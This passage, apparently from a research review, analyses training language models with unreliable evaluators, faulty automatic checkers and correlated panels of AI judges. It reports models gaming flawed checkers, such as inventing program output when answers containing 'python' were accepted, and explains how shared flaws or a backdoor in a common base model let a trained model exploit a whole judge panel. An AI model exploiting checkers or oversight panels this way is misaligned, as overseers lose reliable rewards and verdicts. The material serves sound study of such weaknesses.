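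The algorithm's total regret levelled off near 100. When the same kind of learner used the average of the scores, its regret kept growing in proportion to time, and using the median was even worse. In a separate test, the algorithm failed to learn which evaluators to trust when it audited fewer than about 1% of rounds. Its results improved steeply as the audit rate rose to about 5%, then levelled off.

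The 80% figure overstates the hostile majority. The five evaluators who praised everything favoured no action over another. The other five all told the truth in half of the contexts, and in the other half three of them were reversed and two were honest. The test therefore shows that the algorithm can overcome a reversed majority of three to two in some contexts when the reversed evaluators are honest in the others.

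The comparison also does not show how much the evaluators contributed. Ghasemi and Crowley set up a baseline that could show this, since it learns from the audits alone, but they do not discuss how well it did.

### How many trusted comparisons settle the direction

Hosseini and colleagues leave it to future work to settle TTP's direction with outside information. A few trusted comparisons could do this. After training, the learner has two candidate rewards, r and its reverse, −r, which predict opposite winners for every pair. It can ask a trusted evaluator to judge some pairs and keep the candidate that predicts more of the answers correctly.

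If the trusted evaluator is right 73% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the binomial distribution gives the chance of keeping the right candidate.

| Trusted comparisons | Chance of choosing the right direction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 73% |
| 11 | 95% |
| 23 | 99% |
| 41 | 99.9% |

These numbers do not depend on how many evaluators there are or how many are reversed, but they assume the learner has correctly worked out everything except the direction.

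The trusted comparisons must also come from the disputed contexts. In the repaired proof, the two situations are identical everywhere else, so even a million trusted comparisons about arithmetic would not show who is honest about politics. If 1% of cases are disputed and the learner picks cases at random, it needs about 2,300 trusted comparisons to get 23 useful ones. Evaluators may be reversed on some disputed subjects and not others, so the learner has to check each subject separately. To be 99% sure of getting all ten right when there are ten subjects, it needs about 41 comparisons on each, or 410 in total.

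A learner can avoid most of the waste by looking for where evaluators disagree. In the repaired example, the scores split into opposing groups only in the disputed contexts, so the learner can tell where it needs help but not who is right. It will still use some of the trusted comparisons on questions where honest people disagree.

Trusted labels have to do more work when the errors are not simple reversals. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, study how to correct a large set of labels from an AI model with n trusted human labels. The basic method compares the two kinds of label on the same n examples, estimates the AI model's bias and subtracts it. However many AI labels the learner adds, the average squared error of each training update cannot fall below

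σ²(1 − c²)/n,

where σ² is the variance of an update based on one human label, and c is the correlation between updates based on human and AI labels for the same example. With c = 0.8, the AI labels can make each human label worth up to 2.8. Because the formula squares the correlation, c = −0.8 gives the same result, so labels that are consistently reversed are as useful here as labels that are consistently right. Frankel and colleagues get below this limit by leaving some of the bias uncorrected, which pays off when the AI model's labels are nearly unbiased.

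## Reinforcement learning from faulty automatic checkers

For mathematics and programming tasks, developers often replace evaluators with an automatic checker. The checker can be a program that compares the model's final answer with an answer key or runs the model's code against a set of tests. It can also be another language model, which judges answers too varied for a simple program. The model being trained gets a reward of 1 for each answer the checker accepts and 0 for each one it rejects. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

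Checkers make mistakes even when nobody is trying to deceive the learner. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such mistakes. A program that compares text may reject 0.5 because the answer key has 1/2. On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 maths problems, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers but accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as a checker on the same problems rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. On 28.5% of the tasks sampled from one programming benchmark, an attacker found a fix that was known to be wrong but passed the software tests.

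### How verdicts change the model

Many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to turn these verdicts into training updates. Each update has four steps.

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0.
3. Each answer gets an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
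4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the checker accepts two answers out of eight. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each accepted answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each rejected one has an advantage of −0.58. If the checker accepts all eight or rejects all eight, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

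### Why the sign of J decides the direction

Let a be the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts (false acceptances) and b the share of correct answers that it rejects (false rejections). *Youden's index* is

J = (1 − b) − a.

A perfect checker has J = 1, and one that tosses a coin has J = 0. J is negative if the checker is more likely to accept a wrong answer than a correct one. If each verdict is right with probability α, then J = 2α − 1, so J = 0 corresponds to the majority barrier at α = 1/2.

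Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show how J determines the direction of learning. In the simplest version, every answer is either correct or wrong, and the checker's errors are random, so an answer's chance of acceptance depends only on whether it is correct. Let p be the probability that the model answers a particular question wrongly. The checker then accepts a share

q = (1 − b)(1 − p) + ap = 1 − b − Jp

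of all answers, and the rewards have a standard deviation of s = √(q(1 − q)). Correct answers earn 1 − b on average and wrong ones earn a, so the average advantage of a correct answer is higher by J/s.

Training changes p through its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Reinforcing a wrong answer raises the log-odds in proportion to 1 − p, and reinforcing a correct one lowers them in proportion to p. Weighting both effects by how often each kind of answer occurs gives an average change of −p(1 − p)J/s. A small change in the log-odds changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so

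rate of change of p = −η · (J/s) · p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the size of the training steps. Everything on the right except J is positive. Wrong answers therefore die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. If J is zero, p has no tendency to rise or fall, though it can drift by chance.

A checker that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 40% of correct ones has J = 0.3. If the model is wrong 80% of the time, then out of 100 answers the checker accepts 12 of the 20 correct ones and 24 of the 80 wrong ones. Two thirds of the accepted answers are wrong, but the model still improves because the checker accepts a larger share of the correct answers than of the wrong ones. The average reward is 0.36 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so correct answers have an average advantage of 0.5 and wrong ones have −0.125.

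The errors do slow training. Rad and colleagues' rule of thumb is that training takes 1/J times as long, or 3.3 times for this checker. Solving their formula gives about 3.9 times as long to reduce wrong answers from 80% to 10%, and 8.3 times to reduce them to 1%. The delay grows because false rejections keep the rewards noisy even when nearly every answer is correct. With a perfect checker, the standard deviation of the rewards shrinks as wrong answers become rare, so the few that remain get large negative advantages.

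The model must also answer correctly at least sometimes. If p is 1, there are no correct answers to reinforce, so the formula gives no change whatever the checker does.

### The code-generation experiment

Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a model with three billion parameters, to write Python programs. They ran each program against a set of tests and changed some verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 validation problems on the first attempt. The table shows its average accuracy over five runs after 1,410 training steps.

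| J | False acceptances | False rejections | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changed near J = 0, as predicted. False acceptances also did more harm than false rejections at the same J. Rad and colleagues link this to how quickly the last wrong answers disappear, but that part of their theory favours the checker with no false rejections. The formula suggests a different reason. When 87% of answers are wrong, frequent false acceptances make the rewards much noisier, and the gap in average advantage is 0.68, compared with 1.56 for frequent false rejections.

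Rad and colleagues summarize their theory as "rate, not fate", meaning that random errors change how fast a model learns but not how good it eventually becomes. The experiment does not establish this, because the runs ended while the models trained with noisy checkers were still behind.

### When random errors lower the final accuracy

The loss can be lasting partly because many developers penalise a model for moving away from its starting behaviour. Rad and colleagues show that training then settles where the penalty balances the reward, which depends on J. Suppose 80% of answers start out wrong and η is ten times the strength of the penalty. By their formula, wrong answers settle at about 13% with a perfect checker and 47% with the J = 0.3 checker, however long training continues.

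The loss also depends on the model. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained models on 57,000 maths problems and reversed all the verdicts on a random share of the questions. With 40% of questions reversed, Qwen-2.5-7B peaked at 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. With 50% reversed, it failed to learn. Llama-3.1-8B fell to 0% with only 30% reversed, although J was still 0.4 and the theory predicts slower learning rather than failure. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama's weaker reasoning before training.

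In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026), a model trained on short programming problems lost less than one percentage point of average reward when up to 20% of groups had all their verdicts reversed, and about two points at 30%. There were few runs, and the data at 20% are consistent with a loss of up to 2.9 points.

Errors at the same rate did more harm when they affected individual answers than when they affected every answer to a question. The best average reward was 0.900 without errors. Reversing the results for all answers to 10% of questions lowered it to 0.891, reversing them for 10% of individual answers lowered it to 0.864, and reversing 10% of individual test results lowered it to 0.854. Lv and colleagues had expected errors on individual answers to matter less, which is why they reversed the results for whole questions.

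Reversing a whole group reverses every advantage in it, so with 10% of groups reversed, the average update is 80% of the correct one. Errors on individual answers can also create differences where there should be none. If all eight answers are correct and the checker wrongly rejects one, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65 instead of zero. At an error rate of 10%, such false differences appear in 57% of groups whose answers are all correct.

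Some studies found much larger losses. Gupta and Joshi report that El Mansouri and colleagues measured losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points from independent random errors, with a fixed amount of training and a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Their setup also left out a standard limit on the size of updates, and restoring that limit recovered about 6 points in a short test.

Errors in the answer key are another problem, because the same wrong answer earns a reward every time the question comes up. Zhu and Kang replaced answers in a key with a model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when they replaced 10% of the key and by 9.8 points when they replaced all of it.

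### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Random errors occur at the same rate however the model answers. Many real checkers instead err on answers with a particular feature, which the model can learn to produce. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started with a perfect checker and added one fault at a time. In two of the tests, the checker accepted any answer that contained a certain word.

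| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the two models were right 20.6% and 16.2% of the time.

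The two words had different effects because the models answered differently when they used each one. They opened with "Certainly" and then mostly worked through the sum correctly. Accuracy stopped improving once nearly every answer contained the word, because the checker then accepted almost everything. With "python", the models wrote a short program and made up its output.

To see how the second habit spreads, suppose a model writes ten answers, eight with ordinary arithmetic and two with made-up program output. The checker accepts the two ordinary answers that are correct and both answers with made-up output. Each answer with made-up output then has an advantage of 1.22, while the ordinary answers average −0.31. Training therefore makes ordinary arithmetic less common, even though it is the only method that ever gives the right answer.

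### Which triggers cause a collapse

Egashira and colleagues explain the outcomes by how often the trigger appears before training and by its *conditional advantage*. To calculate the conditional advantage, they score the starting model's answers with a perfect checker and average the advantages of those that contain the trigger. The average is positive if these answers are usually better than the rest.

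They tested 51 three-word phrases as triggers, including these four.

| Trigger phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |

A common trigger with a negative conditional advantage tends to cause a collapse. When the trigger was "reason step by", for example, the model learned to repeat its instructions instead of answering. A rarer trigger of this kind usually fades as the model learns to answer correctly. A trigger with a positive conditional advantage can spread even if it starts out rare, because it appears in good answers. Accuracy then levels off below what it would reach with a perfect checker.

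The value of J before training would not have predicted these results. The phrase "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of answers and about 80% of answers were wrong, so the checker initially accepted at most about 16% of wrong answers. J was therefore at least 0.84, yet the model collapsed, whereas a model in Lv and colleagues' maths experiment learned well with J = 0.2.

A checker with a lower error rate can produce a less accurate model. Egashira and colleagues compared a checker that accepted answers slightly above or below the right one with a checker that accepted errors on only one side. The one-sided checker made fewer mistakes at first but led to lower accuracy, probably because the model learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

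Triggers that work only some of the time are less dangerous. When "python" made the checker accept a wrong answer only half the time, the models did not exploit it, and training was almost as successful as with a perfect checker. When it worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. A likely reason is that correct answers always earned the reward, so they became the better strategy once the model could produce them reliably. Gupta and Joshi say the conditional advantage was too low, but conditional advantage depends only on the perfect checker's verdicts, so it does not change with how often the trigger works.

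False rejections usually do less damage, because a model can learn to avoid them. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo learned to add repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. Both models eventually improved at arithmetic.

### How training turns an honest mistake into an attack

Training changes which answers a faulty checker receives. If some wrong answers earn more reward than the model's usual attempts, training makes them more common, and a mistake that was rare when the developer tested the checker can become its usual verdict. The checker has no goal and cannot choose its errors in response to the model, but an adversary who knew its weaknesses and wanted to mislead the model would exploit the same mistakes.

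Even rare checker errors can come up in training. Egashira and colleagues' main runs produced 256 answers per step for 500 steps, a total of 128,000. A loophole that one answer in 10,000 exploits by chance would appear about 13 times among them. Whether it then spreads depends on how it compares with the model's other answers. A model that never produces the trigger is unaffected. One version of Qwen, already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" and learned as if the checker had been perfect.

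The same thing happens with checkers that nobody has sabotaged. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that tended to accept answers that opened the way a chain of reasoning typically does. During training, 94% of the outputs of the model being trained became just "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly because the model learned to give empty answers. Using several judges helps only if they do not all accept the same bad answers.

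*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined programming tests that accepted some wrong programs because of gaps in their coverage. Gupta and Joshi report that these gaps inflated rewards during training but did not change accuracy on other problems, and that false acceptances did not increase over 800 steps. The model had apparently not found a general way to exploit the gaps.

Developers can look for loopholes before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) lists realistic checker faults, such as accepting the first number in a response or treating printed text as proof that a program works. It shows that simple search can reliably find answers that exploit them, and recommends stress-testing a checker before using it as a reward. Stress-testing is more informative than measuring an average error rate, but it can miss loopholes that appear only after training has changed the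 model's answers.

Trusted checks during training can also help. Egashira and colleagues alternated the faulty checker with a perfect one. For faults that had only kept accuracy lower than it could have been, using the perfect checker on one step in ten was enough to undo most of the harm. With the "python" fault, preventing a collapse required using it on one step in two. In most cases the models kept using the trigger but combined it with correct reasoning, which passed both checkers.

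### Why random rewards sometimes help

If J is zero, a model should not tend to improve. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found an apparent exception in *Spurious Rewards*. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Rewarding answers that matched an incorrect key raised accuracy by 24.1 points, and rewarding the right format raised it by 13.8.

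The same treatment often failed with other models, including Llama 3 and OLMo 2. In the revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues say that the gains from random rewards do not reflect real improvements in capability. They attribute the gains to *clipping*, a feature of GRPO that limits how much a single update can increase the probability of each word or word fragment. With a limit of 20%, an update can raise a probability of 50% to 60%, but a probability of 1% only to 1.2%. Clipping can therefore strengthen behaviors that are already common, even if the rewards contain no information. For Qwen, one such behavior was reasoning in computer code, which tended to go with correct answers.

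In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this explanation. They calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to teach the model anything useful by itself. Clipping makes the model's answers less varied, but they find that this alone does not improve accuracy. They also report gains from random rewards in some Llama models, and suggest that already strong models benefit more.

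Another possibility is that the model had seen the test questions before. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark that the models could not have memorized, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The gains Shao and colleagues found with random rewards also largely disappeared on a maths competition from 2025.

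*Probe with Participation Trophies* (October 2026) provides evidence that the prompt also matters. In its experiments, a version of OLMo 2 was trained with random rewards on meaningless strings of text. The results were very different when an instruction to solve a maths problem came before the string. The paper's explanation is that the instruction can prompt useful behaviour the model already has, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

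Other experiments also suggest that much of what training improves is already in the model. In Egashira and colleagues' tests, the untrained Qwen model was right only 20.6% of the time with a single attempt, but with 16 attempts per question, it answered 86.2% of questions correctly at least once. Lv and colleagues rewarded Qwen-2.5-7B only for using phrases such as "first, I need to", without checking its answers. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 70.2%, then fell as its reasoning became so long that it ran out of space before answering.

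### Whether prior knowledge gets past the majority barrier

These results do not contradict the majority barrier. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, so training would produce the same model even if different answers were correct.

The barrier applies only to a learner without outside knowledge, and a language model has already learned a lot about mathematics from earlier training. Random rewards can bring out that knowledge but cannot correct it. If the model's most common habit led to wrong answers, random rewards could strengthen that habit.

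A higher score on an old benchmark therefore does not show that a checker works. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model, so it is unclear how well the results apply to other models. They recommend testing more than one model family, adding a run with random rewards for comparison, and using benchmarks published after the models were trained.

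## Panels of AI judges that make the same mistakes

Developers who use language models as judges often take a majority vote among several, hoping the rest will outvote any judge that makes a mistake. This works well when the judges err on different cases, but language models share much of their training data and many training methods. Some judges are even the same model with different instructions.

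### Five judges, or one judge five times

Suppose five judges are each right on 70% of yes-or-no cases and their errors are independent. Now suppose they are replaced with five copies of one judge that always give the same verdict.

| | Five independent judges | Five copies of one judge |
|---|---|---|
| The majority is right | 84% | 70% |
| All five agree | 17% | 100% |
| A unanimous verdict is wrong | 1.4% | 30% |

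If each judge is right 70% of the time, the majority of 25 independent judges would be right 98% of the time, while the majority of 25 copies of one judge would still be right only 70% of the time.

A model's verdict can vary from run to run, so copies of the same model do not always agree. But *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), which used seven open models and 250 items, reports strong correlations between a model's repeated verdicts on the same item in every setting it examined.

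Most panels fall somewhere between these extremes. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of r, the panel has

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

A panel's number of *effective votes* is the number of independent judges whose average would have the same error variance as the panel's. If each of n judges has error variance σ² and any two judges' errors have correlation r, the panel's average has error variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent judges has error variance σ²/m, and setting the two equal gives m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r). Five judges with r = 0.25 have 2.5 effective votes. As the panel grows, m approaches 1/r, so at r = 0.25 no panel can have more than four.

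### Nine judges with about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured r for nine leading models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common label was treated as correct. Kohli marked each model's answers right or wrong, then calculated how strongly the two models' errors were correlated in each of the 36 possible pairs of models. Gupta and Joshi cite the result in their review of faulty checkers.

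The average correlation between judges' errors was 0.39, which gives 2.2 effective votes. On RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two responses, Kohli found 1.99 effective votes. For nine judges to have two effective votes, 1 + 8r must equal 4.5, so r must be about 0.44, which is the correlation Kohli measured.

| Task | Effective votes | Majority vote | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
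|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Better response (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Unanimous agreement was also weak evidence that a verdict was right. All nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 of the main test's cases, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Rewording the instructions barely changed the number of effective votes, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

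Some cases are hard for everyone, so even unrelated judges would make some of the same mistakes. Kohli's predictions for independent judges account for this using how much people disagreed about each case. Difficulty explained only 7% of the shortfall on the main test, or 14% with a finer measure. Kohli also estimates that a panel of ten people would have 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the three language tasks, but this comparison favours people because the majority of human labels defines the right answer.

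### Whether stronger models share more errors

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong. More accurate models also agreed more often when wrong, even after the researchers accounted for shared companies and designs.

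*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge got higher scores, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67% of the time, although the Llama model scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the small Qwen model scored 41%.

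Later results from other fields fit this pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, so their three votes count as about 1.2 independent ones. It cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

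It is less clear why judges make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that judges from GPT, Claude and Grok shared more errors than weaker open models did. But when they trained three open models with GRPO, the method described in the previous section, the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly. On one dataset, models from the same family shared fewer errors than models from different families.

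### Why a panel with fewer votes can be more accurate

The number of effective votes measures duplication, not accuracy. Hossain and colleagues' results on 400 RewardBench pairs show the difference.

| Panel | Average judge's accuracy | r | Effective votes | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten judges from five open models | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93% |
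| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90% |
| Those six and five open-model judges | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 92% |

The three strongest judges have the fewest effective votes but the most accurate majority vote. The ten-judge panel's vote looks less accurate partly because ties count as wrong. Adding weak judges to the six strong ones doubled the effective votes and raised accuracy slightly, because weak and strong models tend to fail on different cases. This mixed panel was the most accurate on a second dataset, about the safety of responses.

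An average correlation also doesn't determine how errors combine across three or more judges. Suppose two panels each have three judges, and every judge gets two of four claims wrong. In the first panel, all three judges are right about the first claim and a different pair is wrong about each of the others, so the majority is wrong on three claims. In the second, all three are wrong about the first claim and a different judge is wrong alone about each of the others, so the majority is wrong on only one. The correlation between any two judges' errors is zero in both panels.

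Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often every model fails at once. That rate matters because no vote can produce a right answer that none of the models gave. In one test, all 67 models failed on 5.2% of the maths problems. A standard statistical model based on their pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%.

Some evidence favors panels. Kohli notes that a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues found that panels of small, varied models outperformed single large judges on six datasets. Kohli says the results differ because the earlier study compared panels with a typical judge rather than the best one. A developer who does not know which judge is best may therefore still gain from a panel.

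The effective number of judges also depends on what the panel is used for. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges had only about two effective votes when each verdict counted as right or wrong. They were worth 2.3 to 3.8 people when the goal was to reproduce how people's opinions were divided.

### Counting sources of failure

The limits in earlier sections are on the number of corrupted contributors. A majority vote of nine judges can tolerate four corrupted ones, but this assumes that an attacker has to corrupt them one at a time. If five of the nine are versions of the same base model, a backdoor in that model can corrupt all five. The honest share α then falls from 1 to 4/9 in a single step, below the majority barrier. The attacker gains several votes, as in a sybil attack, but without creating any false identities.

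The relevant number is therefore how many independent sources of failure the panel has. A panel of nine judges, three from each of three unrelated families, can tolerate the failure of one family but not two. If five of the nine judges come from one family, the panel cannot tolerate that family's failure.

A panel of judges from different companies can still offer less protection than the number of companies suggests. In Kohli's main test, the three pairs of judges with the most similar errors all came from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Gupta and Joshi also report that the same kinds of meaningless text can fool judges from several families, though much more often in some families than in others. If a model in training finds a flaw that most of the panel shares, it can exploit the panel's vote as easily as it could exploit a single faulty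 checker.

Measuring r on ordinary cases can miss a backdoor that the judges share, because their errors may be unrelated on every test case that lacks the trigger.

### Choosing judges from different families

Using judges from different model families has only a small measured benefit. In Kohli's main test, the average correlation was 0.44 between judges from the same family and 0.39 between judges from different ones. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families reduced the number of effective votes from 2.18 to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same cases.

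Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that helps to explain this. If two judges accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept the same false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two judges each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4% of false claims. A correlation of 0.36 between their errors raises this to 9.8%. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers it only to 8.2%, while keeping the correlation at 0.36 and cutting each judge's error rate to 15% would lower it to 6.8%.

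Gorbett and colleagues saw a similar pattern in classifiers that read a model's internal activity to tell whether it treats a claim as true. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both classifiers accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Choosing judges by their measured errors works better than choosing them by brand. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members. This raised their measure of diversity by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The swaps removed strong judges that duplicated each other and added weaker ones ranked between 15th and 32nd. Chen likewise found that a varied panel beat a more uniform one of the same average quality. However, a developer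 needs cases with known answers to measure judges' errors.

### What human-labelled cases can fix

Cases labelled by people show how accurate each judge is and which judges fail together. Kohli's estimate of the effective votes stabilised after about 200 cases. Labels can also show whether a complicated voting rule is worth using. Hossain and colleagues used 100 labelled cases to choose between four rules on each of eight new datasets, and the method picked a simple majority every time.

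Labels cannot make a panel's votes more independent. When Kohli used labels to weight judges by accuracy, the accuracy of the vote on the main test rose from 72.0% to 72.2%. The Dawid–Skene model, which estimates judges' accuracy from agreement alone, lowered it to 70.7%. Across all four datasets, neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Gupta and Joshi note that a method designed to account for correlated judges helped in another study, but nobody has tested it as a source of rewards for training.

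A developer may do better by using the labels to pick or train one good judge. Picking the best judge would have gained 6.5 points over the panel on Kohli's SNLI test. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests judgments of advertising in chatbot responses, a vote of eight judges was about as accurate as the best single judge, and a small model trained on human preferences beat the vote.

A random sample of labelled cases often misses rare flaws that the judges share. If a shared flaw affects 1% of cases, a sample of 200 will miss it 13% of the time. If it affects 0.1%, the sample will miss it 82% of the time. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, using its verdicts alongside true labels and correcting for its bias can reduce the number of true labels needed by at most half.

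### Scoring judges by how well they predict each other

*Peer prediction* scores each judge without labels, by how well its report predicts another judge's report. Suppose half of all answers are good and honest judges are independently right 80% of the time. If one judge finds an answer good, another will too with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. The scorer therefore treats a report of "good" as a 68% forecast that the other judge will say "good", and a report of "bad" as a 32% forecast.

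The scorer then rates the forecast with a rule that rewards accurate probabilities, such as 1 − (1 − f)², where f is the probability the forecast gave to the other judge's actual report. If a judge's assessment is that the answer is good, its expected score is 0.78 for reporting that and 0.65 for reporting the opposite. Honest reporting therefore gives the higher expected score as long as the other judge is honest.

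If both judges instead call every long answer good and every short one bad, their reports always match and each scores 0.90. They score higher than honest judges even if length has nothing to do with quality. They don't have to plan this, because two models that learned the same bias from similar training data would also score 0.90.

*Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler system that pays judges for scoring close to the panel's consensus. A judge gains trust if its score is within 5 points of the consensus on a ten-point scale and loses trust otherwise. This has the same weakness as the voting scores for AI agents described earlier. If most judges share an error, they can gain trust while the judges who were right lose it. In the paper's simulations, using a median or trimmed mean brought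 the consensus closer to the truth than plain averaging, but both methods only work if most judges are reliable.

Any method that relies only on agreement among the judges must give the same reports the same scores, whether the judges agree because they are right or because they share an error.

Checking judges' answers for contradictions can expose some shared errors without labels. Gorbett and colleagues ask two judges about a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both judges accept both claims, they must share an error. After correcting for the judges' tendency to say yes, this check caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both judges accepted in their written answers. It misses cases where both judges accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

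### When judges do little better than guessing

Some judgments can't be checked against an answer key or a logical opposite. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. The test uses 92 pairs in which one researcher was confident and saw a clear difference. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal 77% of the time.

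The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the preferred answer 60% of the time. That is only just above the range expected from guessing, which is about 40% to 60% with only 92 pairs. Every other model fell within that range. Fable 5 reached 60% only with a lot of reasoning, and scored 48% at its low effort setting.

Adding more judges like these would not make a panel more accurate. If each judge is right half the time and their errors are independent, the majority is also right half the time, however many judges there are. If each is right 45% of the time, the majority of five independent judges is right 41% of the time. A majority of thirteen independent judges who are each right 60% of the time would match the researchers' 77%, but thirteen copies of Fable 5 would not be independent.

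Baig and colleagues found a bias that several models might share, though they did not measure how strongly the models' errors correlate. Each proposal responded to a question, and judges were instructed not to focus on how well it answered. Models often focused on this anyway. On the 18 pairs where both proposals responded to the same question, removing the question raised the models' accuracy by 17 points.

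A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement objected that neither side had enough time to form a considered opinion, since the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal and the models wrote little and could not search the web. More effort might improve both sides' judgments, but trusted labels for this kind of work already take a lot of time to produce. At the scheduled pace, the scoring and discussion took about 90 hours of researchers' time, or roughly an hour for each pair in the test. Researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before discussing their scores with a partner, and 68% of the time on confident judgments made after discussion.
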